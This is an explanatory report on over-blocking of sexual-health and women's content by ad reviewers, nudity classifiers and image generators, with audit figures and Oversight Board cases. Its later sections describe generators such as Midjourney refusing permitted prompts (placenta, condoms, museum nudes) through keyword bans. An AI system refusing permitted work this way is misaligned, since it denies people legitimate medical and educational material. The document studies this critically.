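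Opponents of filtering share this complaint with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that wants stronger protection for children. Its *Parents’ Survey* says that filters let obscene material through and also block information on medical treatment.

### How advertising review goes wrong

Reviewers reject many health advertisements for their wording rather than their pictures. *Do Facebook and Instagram Treat Adult Products for Men and Women Differently*, an article by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives Facebook's own examples. An advertiser may offer a lubricant "to relieve vaginal dryness" but may not write "Use our gel to dramatically improve your sex life", even though the two products could be identical. The reviewer has to decide whether the advertiser is promising health or pleasure, and many advertisers promise both.

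In January 2025, Instagram told Irene Breen, head of the Irish company BellaMoon, that it was removing an advertisement for the company's pillow for pregnant women. Breen says Meta told her by phone that the problem was the word "pregnancy" in the product's name. A screenshot from the company, published by The Independent, shows the word with a line through it. Changing the advertisement was not enough, because Meta also reviewed the page it linked to. Breen says she had to delete the word from her entire website, rename the product and change every web address that contained it. Meta lifted the restriction after ten months of discussions, during which the company lost a lot of money.

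The rule may have had nothing to do with sex, although newspapers have presented the case as prudishness about pregnancy. According to Zakir-Hussain (2025), in *‘They made us feel like pregnancy was a bad word’*, Meta had reclassified the pillow as a medical device. If so, the word "pregnancy" may have counted as evidence of a medical claim. After the BBC covered the story in October 2026, Meta denied that the word was banned on its platforms and said people could use it freely in posts. Its statement did not address the advertisement Breen had complained about.

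Meta has refused other sexual-health advertisements as political rather than for nudity. Since 6 October 2025 it has banned political advertising in the European Union, including advertisements on "social issues", a category that covers health. The German article *Werbung auf Instagram* reports that Meta then rejected an advertisement in which Deutsche Aidshilfe, an HIV charity, offered free red ribbons for World AIDS Day. Meta's guidance for advertisers forbids messages such as "We must fight inequality" but allows plain announcements, such as one for the opening of a civil rights exhibition. The offer of free ribbons looks much more like a plain announcement, so Meta probably misapplied the ban.

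Index on Censorship's *Big tech suspends ads for sexual health groups in Australia* (2026) reports that Facebook refused an Australian HIV charity's advertisements about treatments that prevent transmission, citing its policy on social issues, elections and politics. The charity suspects that hostile users had made spurious complaints. A second Australian HIV charity said a platform approved a set of posts one day and blocked them the next.

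### Surveys of rejected advertisers

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group. In 2022 it produced its first report with Origin, a start-up that treats pelvic health problems. Marketing-Interactive's *Facebook and Instagram accused of rejecting women's health ads* says the report studied 60 businesses, all of which had had an advertisement rejected by Facebook or Instagram. Of these, 44 answered a survey, and half of them said Facebook had suspended their advertising account. The Center distributed the survey by email and through networks of women's health founders on LinkedIn. As with CensHERship's survey, people who had had trouble were more likely to answer.

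The Center's 2025 report covers 159 businesses, charities and creators. According to Femtech Insider, Meta had rejected advertisements from 84% of the businesses and 76% of the non-profits, and 66% of respondents had had rejections from Google. Amazon had removed product listings for 64%, and TikTok had removed ordinary posts for 55%. Neither Femtech Insider nor Context explains how the Center found its respondents. Frida, a company that sells maternal health products and has campaigned on the issue for years, supported the research.

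Such figures give the share of organisations that have ever had an advertisement rejected, which rises with the number of advertisements each one submits. They also count both correct and mistaken rejections. For both reasons, they would not be error rates even if the sample were perfectly representative.

Researchers can measure an error rate directly by submitting advertisements that the rules allow and counting the refusals. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) did this for election rules, using advertisements for things such as parks, parades and products. Facebook wrongly refused 10 of 238, or 4.2%, and Google none of 239. If Facebook wrongly refused health advertisements at the same rate, and each refusal were independent, a company that submitted 50 would have an 88% chance of at least one refusal. A survey result of 84% is therefore compatible with a reviewer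 that gets more than 95% of advertisements right, as well as with a much less accurate one.

The surveys show that the problem affects many organisations and several platforms, and roughly how much it costs them. Respondents estimated that Meta's restrictions cost them up to $5 million a year each, although a company can only guess what an advertisement that never ran would have earned.

The claims also tend to become stronger as people repeat them. Health Tech World's *The femtech companies taking on Big Tech over digital censorship* describes an earlier CensHERship survey, in which 95% of 95 respondents, including consumers, reported at least one problem with censorship. In an article for LBC, Prince apparently refers to the same result, but writes that 95% of women's health educators were "shadow banned" in the past year.

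### Men's and women's products

Campaigners argue that platforms are more lenient with men's products. In March 2025, six British and European companies complained to the European Commission. In the examples they collected, Meta refused an advertisement for a "natural libido supplement" aimed at women in menopause, citing its ban on promoting sexual pleasure, but accepted one for a men's treatment in which a customer said he felt more confident about sex, "Almost like I was 18 again". Amazon let Béa Fertility use the word "semen" but not "vagina".

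Part of the difference may come from the rule itself. Meta classes erectile dysfunction as a health condition and allows advertisements for treatments, while it can treat a product for women's libido as sexual enhancement. Even a reviewer who applied that distinction consistently would favour men. But the men's advertisement also promised better sex, so the rule does not seem to justify allowing it and refusing the women's.

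The pairs come from companies with a complaint, which had no reason to look for men's advertisements that Meta refused or women's that it accepted. They show that Meta's decisions were inconsistent, but not how often they favour men or by how much. Prince writes that platforms are three times more likely to block posts about women's health than men's, but gives no source. An audit like the one on election rules could measure any bias by submitting matched pairs of advertisements that differ only in the sex of the customer.

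American legislators raised the 2022 report in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (Office of Senator Hirono, 2023). They noted that Meta had since added more examples of permitted health advertisements to its policy. Wood, of CensHERship, thinks such changes are not enough, because software can still flag material that the policy allows. She also says that the companies' policy departments work separately from one another.

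The companies mostly cite their rules and appeals in response. Google told Context that it had long allowed advertisements for many sexual-health products and had recently widened its policy. TikTok said its guidelines apply to "everyone and everything". Meta did not reply to Context or The Independent in 2025, but said in 2026 that it allows advertisements for sexual and reproductive health, with some limits to avoid offending people in different countries and cultures.

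LinkedIn answered more specifically that it allows educational posts about health as long as they do not promote particular products or services. This rule is hard to follow for a company whose educational posts also serve as marketing. However, LinkedIn had given one lubricant maker a different reason for removing its posts on endometriosis and postnatal recovery, saying that they promoted "illegal products and services".

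### Age limits on sexual-health material

A platform can also restrict sexual-health material to adults. Adults then have to prove their age or sign in, and teenagers, the intended audience for much sex education, cannot see it. Prince, whose employer makes Bodyform period pants, says platforms blocked one Bodyform campaign 16 times in a month. The advertisement contained blood, a picture of a period product and the phrase "menstrual cycle", and the company learned that the advertisement would need an 18+ limit. Most girls start menstruating several years before 18, so the limit would exclude many of the people who need the product. In the Center for Intimacy Justice's 2025 survey, 58% of respondents said Google had restricted their advertisements or limited them by age.

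Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites to check users' ages before showing them pornography. In December 2025 an MP asked the government how it was protecting women's health content from inappropriate restriction. The minister answered that the Act "does not set out to prevent adults from seeking out legal content" (Narayan, 2025, *Social Media*). For a 15-year-old, access to a page about contraception depends on whether the platform puts it in the same category as pornography.

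Australia has gone further by banning younger teenagers from holding social media accounts. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group ReproUncensored, told Index on Censorship that the ban may have led to recent restrictions on sexual-health groups by making platforms more cautious. Her group has documented nearly 600 cases in Australia and elsewhere. But the ban cannot have caused the HIV charity's dispute, because Facebook and YouTube first suspended the charity's advertisements in 2023, well before it began. To test Dimitratou's explanation, researchers would need to compare how often platforms refused similar material before and after the ban.

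Some young Australians see sex education as part of the answer to pornography. In *Young People’s Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia*, 34 of 257 written comments called for better sexual-health education, including teaching about consent and pornography. An age check that also covered sex education would keep that teaching from the teenagers it is meant for.

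## Unequal error rates by gender and skin tone

The companies that compared men's and women's health advertisements could not tell whether Meta's rule or its reviewers favoured men. Images are easier to study because researchers can run the same classifier on pictures of men and women and compare the results.

Unequal treatment has four possible sources. The written rule may forbid in women what it allows in men. The training images may combine pornography that mostly shows women with ordinary pictures that mostly don't. The people who label those images may see a woman in a sports bra as sexual and a shirtless man as athletic. A company may also use the same blocking threshold for everyone, even though permitted pictures of women tend to score higher. The last three sources produce enforcement errors, but a better classifier cannot correct an unequal rule.

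### Meta's rule on female nipples

In 2021 and 2022, an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary posted two photographs of themselves on Instagram. In the first, both were bare-chested with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In the second, one was clothed and the other covered their nipples with their hands. They wrote in the captions that one of them would soon have top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest, and that they were raising money for it.

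Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), three users reported the first post and reviewers cleared it, but a reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Meta's automated systems flagged the second post three times. Reviewers cleared it twice, and a reviewer removed it the third time. A nudity classifier raised the last two flags, although the nudity rule at the time allowed topless pictures with covered nipples.

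Meta could not explain the reviewers' decisions, but its internal guidance probably contributed to them. The guidance treated a link to a site such as Patreon as a possible offer of sex, and a covered female breast as a sexually suggestive pose. A topless picture with a fundraising link could therefore seem to meet both conditions for solicitation. The couple's appeals failed, and Meta restored the posts only after the Board took the cases.

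Repeated review causes unequal treatment because a post stays up only if every reviewer clears it. If each reviewer wrongly removes 5% of permitted posts, and their mistakes are independent, a permitted post reviewed four times has about a 19% chance of removal. People whose pictures attract more automatic flags or hostile reports will therefore lose more permitted posts, even if the reviewers treat every picture alike.

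More broadly, the Board criticized the nudity rule, which banned uncovered female nipples outside a list of exceptions. To apply it, a reviewer had to decide whether the nipples were female, whether the person's gender identity qualified for an exception, and sometimes whether there was surgical scarring. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, the guidance was to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule. The Board noted that Meta would remove a picture of female-looking nipples posted by a cisgender woman (one whose gender matches her sex at birth) but allow the same picture from someone who identified as non-binary.

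The Board asked Meta to write clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after a full assessment of the effects on human rights. Its members disagreed about what this would require. Some wanted one rule for all bodies. Others accepted that in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual intimate imagery without treating the sexes differently. A third group thought human rights law permits such distinctions if they have reasonable and objective grounds.

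In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the recommendation only in part and promised an internal review instead of the full assessment. It said it had changed the policy more than 13 times in five years. It also argued that allowing all nudity would lead to more sharing of intimate images without consent, and that women and gender non-conforming people might suffer most.

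That argument could justify treating the sexes differently if a stolen topless photograph harms a woman more than a man. But a rule that does so also removes pictures that women choose to post of themselves, so it restricts women more than men as well as protecting them more. Meta still forbids visible female nipples outside its exceptions.

### Three classifiers and ordinary photographs

To measure how much inequality the software adds, researchers need pictures that the rule allows for both sexes. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three free classifiers on such pictures in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*.

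The first, NSFW-CNN, is a convolutional network that sorts images into five categories and flags any with a "porn" score above 0.7. The second, CLIP-classifier, feeds the output of CLIP's image network into a small network trained on about 242,000 images, and uses the same threshold. The third, CLIP-distance, is the Stable Diffusion filter, which compares images with stored sensitive concepts.

The researchers used two image collections in which people had already recorded the apparent gender of everyone shown. Google Conceptual Captions contains pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO is a widely used set of photographs labelled with the objects in them. The researchers kept only pictures in which everyone appeared to be the same gender, which left 11,106 from Google Conceptual Captions and 11,628 from MSCOCO. A control set contained 11,685 pictures without people. The table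 shows the share of pictures each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | Web pictures, women | Web pictures, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

(The paper gives 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on pictures without people, but that does not match its count of 10 flagged pictures. The table uses the count.)

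The CLIP-classifier flagged web pictures of women 28 times as often as those of men, a far wider gap than the roughly three percentage points that Riccio and colleagues found for painted nudes with two of their classifiers. On MSCOCO, however, CLIP-distance flagged almost the same share of pictures of women (1.246%) as of men (1.235%).

The two CLIP-based filters start from the same type of image network, which their developers did not retrain. Their gaps in error rates differ so much that CLIP itself is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The CLIP-classifier's extra training probably added much of its gap, although the two filters also turn scores into decisions differently. The classifier's developers did not say how they chose the 242,000 training images, so outsiders cannot check whether most of the unsafe ones showed women.

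Leu and colleagues treated every picture as safe and every flag as a mistake. That assumption is more doubtful for the web collection, which has looser standards and includes some pictures with a sexual tone. They also did not match the women's and men's pictures for clothing or pose. If the women appeared in swimwear or lingerie more often, part of the gap comes from clothing rather than gender.

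That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The gap also persists in MSCOCO for two of the three classifiers. At the MSCOCO rates, the CLIP-classifier would on average flag about five of every 100 everyday pictures posted by a woman, and fewer than one of every 100 posted by a man. Developers who used it to clean their training data would also lose many more pictures of women than of men.

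The test did not measure recall, because the team lacked reliable sets of forbidden images and had ethical concerns about downloading them. A classifier that wrongly flags more images of women may also catch more of the forbidden ones. That would not excuse the mistakes, but it would matter to anyone choosing between these filters.

### What the heatmaps show

The researchers made heatmaps to see which parts of a picture raised its score. For the two CLIP-based filters, they used RISE, which covers random parts of an image and rescores it many times. Areas appear red on the map if covering them tends to lower the score. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal calculations to find the regions that most influenced the result.

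The CLIP-classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every flagged picture. In one example, the red area was on a woman's face although a man beside her was showing much more skin. NSFW-CNN also responded to women's faces, to hands and to people eating. The CLIP-distance maps highlighted faces less often and objects more often, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. When this filter flagged someone eating, the red area was usually on the food, not the mouth.

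These results fit the small gender gap for CLIP-distance. A filter that mistakes a doughnut for something sexual wrongly flags images of both sexes, while one that relies on women's faces wrongly flags mostly women. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that the researchers associated with femininity or gender nonconformity, which also suggests that some classifiers use signs of femininity as evidence of sexual content.

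The maps show which parts of a picture contributed to its score, but not why. A network might focus on a face because it has learned that women are more common in pornography, or because it responds to an expression or heavy make-up. The researchers also studied maps only for flagged pictures. If the classifier relies mainly on faces in every picture, a face marked red doesn't distinguish a mistaken score from a correct one. The error rates are better evidence of unequal treatment, and the maps offer a plausible explanation of how it arises.

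### Children and young adults

The web collection also recorded people's apparent age, but the text of the paper disagrees with its own table. According to the text, NSFW-CNN and the CLIP-classifier flagged children most often, while CLIP-distance flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often. The table reverses the two CLIP-based filters. It gives these rates:

| Classifier | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
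|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

By these figures, the CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of children less often than pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. The filters generally flagged pictures of younger people more often than pictures of middle-aged people, but the rate did not fall steadily with age for all three filters. The oldest group had only 223 pictures.

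Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, so exposed skin may partly explain the flags. The assumption that every flag is a mistake is also weaker for these images, because platforms such as Meta have separate rules for nude pictures of children.

### Skin tone

All three classifiers flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people. The numbers in brackets are approximate counts worked out from the published rates.

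| Classifier | Web pictures, lighter | Web pictures, darker | MSCOCO, lighter | MSCOCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.7% (63) | 0.1% (1) | 0.5% (52) | 0.2% (3) |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.4% (719) | 1.9% (20) | 2.4% (250) | 1.2% (16) |
| CLIP-distance | 5.2% (447) | 1.6% (17) | 1.6% (169) | 0.7% (10) |

Leu and colleagues advise caution because there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. The widest gap is between 719 flags among 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 20 among 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people. Chance alone probably does not explain a gap that large. If the 1,048 pictures were a random sample, the true rate for darker-skinned people would most likely be between 1.2% and 2.9%. The MSCOCO result for NSFW-CNN is much weaker evidence because the filter flagged three pictures of darker-skinned people,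 and would have flagged only six or seven at the rate for lighter-skinned people.

A bigger problem is that the two groups may differ in ways other than skin tone. The paper does not give separate rates for darker-skinned women, so gender could explain some of the apparent effect of skin tone. If gender alone affected the CLIP-classifier's results, women would have to make up about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and 7% of the darker-skinned group to produce the gap in the web pictures. An imbalance that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap, as could differences in clothing or pose.

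A low false positive rate for darker-skinned people may mean that a classifier responds less to them in any picture, which could happen if it learned mostly from pornography with light-skinned performers. It would then also miss more of the forbidden pictures of them, including intimate images shared without consent. Only a test of recall, the share of forbidden images the classifier catches, could reveal this.

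In 2020, however, Instagram repeatedly removed a photograph of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size British model, in which she covered her breasts with her arms. Her supporters said that Instagram left up similar pictures of thin white women, and Instagram later relaxed its rule on how people could hold their breasts. The case cannot separate any effect of her skin colour from that of her size. Meta's current ban on squeezing breasts may disadvantage larger women, because it depends partly on a clear change of shape, and the same grip is likely to change the shape of a large breast more.

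A rule can also affect some cultures more than others. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covers four posts. In July 2024, a nudity classifier removed an apparent tourist's photograph of two bare-chested Himba women in traditional dress in Namibia, and a reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. A reviewer also removed a video of a Himba man dancing with bare-chested women in the background.

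Meta ultimately left the other two posts up. One was a Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women, which Meta first removed and then restored after the party approached a personal contact at the company. The other was a German newspaper's post about parenting in a Mayan village, illustrated with what appeared to be a photograph of a Karo woman from Ethiopia.

All four posts broke the written rule, so the classifier was right about the Himba photograph by the standard engineers use. Meta allowed the party's and the newspaper's posts under exceptions that only its policy staff can grant. Both accounts were in a programme that gives certain users extra review, which the two users who posted the Himba pictures apparently did not have.

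The Board ordered Meta to restore the Himba posts because going bare-chested is an accepted custom among the Himba and the women showed signs of consenting to being filmed. A majority also ordered the removal of the Karo photograph because it misrepresented Mayan customs. The Board asked Meta to publish its exception for Indigenous women. Meta promised to explore doing so in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), but its current nudity standard does not mention the exception.

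Survey evidence is less specific. The Oversight Board cites a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which transgender people reported high levels of content removals and deleted accounts, typically over nudity and sexual content. Black users also reported more removals than others, but their removed posts often concerned racism and racial justice. The survey is therefore evidence that moderation burdens Black users, but not that nudity filters do.

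These findings are compatible with the classifier test because the two measure different things. Leu and colleagues ran free models on ordinary pictures, while a platform's removals also depend on its written rule, complaints from other users and the reviewers. If hostile users report Black women more often, Black women can lose more pictures even when the platform's classifier flags their pictures less often. Self-reports also depend on whether people notice a removal, remember it and believe the stated reason.

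In research cited by the Oversight Board, Witt, Suzor and Huggins found that up to 22% of the pictures of women's bodies removed from Instagram were apparent false positives. That figure is a share of removed pictures, so it cannot be compared with the CLIP-classifier's 18.5%, which is a share of permitted ones.

### The Guardian's tests of commercial classifiers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell image classifiers to other businesses. Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, two journalists working for the Guardian, tested these classifiers on hundreds of photographs. The results appear in the Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023).

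One photograph, released by the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to carry out a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label is the easiest to defend, since it describes what is visible rather than the picture's purpose. Amazon said that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate. If a customer blocked the photograph by removing everything with that label, the customer would be partly responsible.

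Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of a pregnant belly a 90% score for being sexually suggestive, and Google's rated it very likely to be racy. The photograph was much like the one in Louise Thompson's removed post.

Mauro then photographed himself. Microsoft's tool gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was held beside him. Wearing the bra covered skin, so a filter that only counted skin would have lowered the score.

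Most of these examples show only that a classifier can make mistakes. One misclassified breast examination photograph disproves the claim that a classifier never confuses medical images with sexual ones, but it does not show how often this happens, because the journalists chose which pictures to test and publish. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. The article gives no figures from that investigation, and the journalists' examples cannot show whether the rates differ.

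The bra test is stronger because the man stayed the same and one main thing changed, so it is good evidence that the bra raised the score in those photographs. No woman was in the picture, so the test does not directly show how the tool treats women, but a classifier that treats a bra as sexual will tend to give higher scores to people who wear one. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype*, a guide for investigative reporters, adds that a picture with a score of 97% would be "severely suppressed" on social media. The test did not show this, because suppression depends on how a platform acts on the score.

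The journalists tried to connect scores with reach. Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and one of two men in underwear 14%. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the women's picture got eight views in an hour and the men's got 655. The gap is suspiciously large, but it comes from a single pair of posts, and LinkedIn did not say whether it used Microsoft's scores to rank them. A test with many matched pairs, posted in random order, would be much more convincing.

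Carolina Are, a researcher who also teaches pole dancing, noticed a similar difference in 2019. Her pictures did not appear under the hashtag #FemaleFitness, while shirtless, oiled men remained visible under #MaleFitness. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, depends on Instagram for all her business and now hides nipples in her pictures, although she finds this offensive to women. In the Guardian's tests, classifiers rated several of her photographs, including one of a pregnant belly, as racy, nude or explicitly sexual. Neither account proves that a classifier limited the women's reach.

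### Labellers and their preferences

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told the journalists that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might associate exercise with fitness in men but with sex in women. The article also suggests that the labellers may have come from a more conservative culture than the tools' users in Europe and the United States. Both explanations are guesses, because the companies have not identified the labellers. Abeba Birhane, who studies large image collections, said that raciness has no agreed definition, so the choice of labellers affects the result even if they all work carefully.

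Research on image generators gives some indirect support to the idea that human judgements introduce a gender gap. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict which generated pictures people will like. One of these, PickScore, learned from the choices of anonymous users who compared pictures on a website. The researchers adjusted the random starting point of several image generators to raise the PickScore of their output, using requests such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone".

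The share of pictures flagged by an NSFW classifier rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and seven for men. Because a picture can become more sexual without triggering a classifier, the researchers also measured exposed skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

This makes it more plausible that a model can learn to sexualise women from people's choices when nobody asked for sexual pictures. It does not show what the labellers of a nudity filter do, since the PickScore users were choosing pictures they preferred. Some of the effect may also come from CLIP, on which PickScore is based, or from the generators.

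### One threshold for everyone

Even with careful labellers and balanced training images, a filter can have unequal false positive rates if one group's pictures break the rule more often, which is likely when the rule bans female but not male nipples. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures of women and 20 of 10,000 pictures of men are forbidden, and that the filter has a recall of 90% and a precision of 50% for both groups. It would then wrongly block 90 of the 9,900 allowed pictures of women (0.9%) and 18 of the 9,980 allowed pictures of men (0.2%).

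The filter catches 90 forbidden pictures of women and wrongly flags 90 permitted ones, a false positive rate of 0.9%. For men it catches 18 and wrongly flags 18, a false positive rate of 0.2%. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and precision *q*:

false positive rate = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *r*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If recall and precision are the same for both sexes, the group whose pictures break the rules more often must have the higher false positive rate. A sex-based rule can therefore cause women to lose permitted pictures as well as forbidden ones. But under the same assumptions, a 28-fold gap in false positive rates like the CLIP-classifier's would require violations to be about 28 times as common in women's pictures as in men's.

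A company could equalize the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for women. The filter would then miss more forbidden pictures of women, including those shared without consent. It would also have to guess the sex of the person in each picture. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three gender classifiers on computer-generated faces and found that they misclassified women's faces substantially more often than men's. A woman misclassified as a man would get the lower threshold, so her pictures would again be more likely to be wrongly blocked. Training the filter on more ordinary pictures of women could reduce the gap without requiring it to guess anyone's sex.

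## Nudity filters in image generators

A social network's filter acts on pictures that already exist, but a company that runs an image generator can act earlier. It can remove nudity from the images the model learns from, refuse the user's written request (the *prompt*), or check the finished picture before showing it. OpenAI does all three. When a prompt or finished picture is blocked by mistake, the user usually sees a refusal. A gap in the training images makes the pictures worse or less varied, and the user gets no message.

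### Filtering the training images

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, the image generator it released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It first removed violent and sexual images, according to an account of its methods from that year. Staff defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples that did and did not fit, and trained a classifier on them. They then labelled images that were difficult for the classifier and trained it again. For the final pass they chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, because they thought it would be much easier to teach the model something new later than to make it forget something.

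The filters removed roughly 5% of the images, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. OpenAI did not report the removals by subject, so outsiders cannot tell how many were paintings, medical illustrations or pictures of nursing mothers.

The filters also removed images of women more often than images of men. OpenAI compared two otherwise identical versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one trained on filtered images and the other on unfiltered images. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI's count of words in the captions showed that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

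If "woman" and "man" had each appeared 1,000 times before filtering, "woman" would have appeared 860 times afterwards and "man" 940 times. The share for "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%, which seems too little to explain the change in the chief executives. The filters may have removed many more women from certain kinds of picture, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI suggested that the filters removed more women because the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifier may have been biased.

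OpenAI corrected the imbalance by *reweighting*, which makes some of the remaining images count more in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a collection that had equal numbers of each. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting every dog twice restores the balance.

To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If *P* is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered one, its weight is

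weight = *P* / (1 − *P*)

An image with a *P* of 0.8 therefore counts four times. Images that resemble the removed ones get the highest weights. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad groups of images that the filter had reduced, rather than reproduce the filter's exact decisions.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions were each within about 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. (It is unclear which was which, because OpenAI lists the two words in a different order from its earlier figures.) This corrected most of the imbalance in the captions, and the model's pictures also moved closer to those of the unfiltered version. But reweighting can only change how much the remaining images count. If the filter had removed every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting could have restored the share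 of women without restoring any of those photographs.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual imagery. OpenAI said this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it published no figures for the improvement.

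OpenAI's later measurements do not show how well this worked, because they do not isolate the effect of the training filter. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 card that DALL-E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, young and female. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that when a prompt described one person without giving a gender, DALL-E 3 drew a man 86% of the time. These results also depend heavily on which prompts were chosen and on how ChatGPT rewrote them before they reached the generator.

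### Badly drawn anatomy

Some users blame filtered training images when a generator draws bodies badly. This is plausible, since a model is unlikely to learn the shape of something missing from its examples, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI's comparison of the two GLIDE models was the right kind of experiment, but the company reported how filtering affected explicit content and the balance between groups, not anatomical accuracy.

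Removing training images doesn't necessarily make a generator worse. In another experiment, OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its training images because they were near-duplicates of images it kept, and human judges slightly preferred the resulting model. That result may not apply to nudes, because removing them may leave no similar images in the training data.

Ordinary pictures of a subject may also have been rare before any filtering. For The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), a reporter asked the generator Midjourney for a realistic picture about ending a pregnancy and got a grotesquely distorted body. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, speculated that the internet had too little ordinary material on abortion for the model to learn from. His explanation and the users' are both guesses, and testing either would require training the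 same model with and without the filtered images and asking people with medical knowledge to grade the drawings.

### Refusing the request

In early 2023, Midjourney refused any prompt containing a banned word. The banned words included "cervix", "vulva", "urethra", "sperm", "fallopian tubes" and "mammary glands", but not "liver" or "kidney". Julia Rockwell, a data analyst, discovered the pattern when she tried to make a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. The Intercept later found that Midjourney also banned "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" but accepted "stethoscope".

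Midjourney's written rules banned nudity and sexual organs, and the company compared its limits to those of a PG-13 film. Its word list did not distinguish between requests that broke these rules and requests that did not. Refusing an anatomical drawing of a vulva was probably correct under the rules, so objections to that refusal are objections to the rules themselves. Refusing images of a placenta or a packet of condoms was an enforcement error, because a placenta is not a sexual organ and a packet of condoms contains no nudity.

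The bans had a purpose beyond modesty, because the model behind them was unreliable. The reporter and Rockwell both got pictures with nudity and injuries from a medical request that the list had failed to catch. Banning the subject would have prevented these pictures, but also harmless ones. Howe objected that word bans produce many mistakes of both kinds and that companies use them because they are cheap. He preferred to correct the training images, either by removing all sexualised ones or by including equal numbers of men and women among them. OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 2 suggests that removing sexualised images has drawbacks too.

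Midjourney's refusal message named the banned word, so users knew what had gone wrong. It also warned that they could lose access if they got round the filter to break the rules. When the same reporter asked DALL-E 2 for abortion pills in the style of Matisse, it refused with only a general message that the request might not follow the content policy. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and would not depend on banned words. The company moved away from its list in May 2023.

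Image generators have still refused prompts over particular subjects. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 prompts on five models: Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing) and three models from Stability AI. The prompts covered subjects that can carry a stigma, such as illness, poverty and women's health. About 24% of the 805 attempts met some form of moderation. The researchers chose sensitive subjects on purpose and tried each prompt only once per model, so 24% is not the refusal rate for an ordinary user.

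All five models refused every prompt containing "nude" or a word derived from it, including requests for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and for "an image of visitors viewing a nude sculpture in a museum". But the Stability AI models and Midjourney drew some nude figures when asked for versions of famous works such as Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*. Their checks on finished pictures evidently allowed some artistic nudity. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the refusals probably depended on keywords rather than context.

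Whether these decisions were mistakes depends on the provider's rules. The researchers read the guidelines of five providers. All five banned explicit nudity, but only OpenAI and Midjourney also banned non-explicit nudity. Under its written rules, Midjourney was right to refuse the museum scene and wrong to draw a nude Venus. For Stability AI, the reverse was probably true. DALL-E 3 is harder to judge because the researchers used it through Microsoft, whose guidelines did not mention non-explicit nudity.

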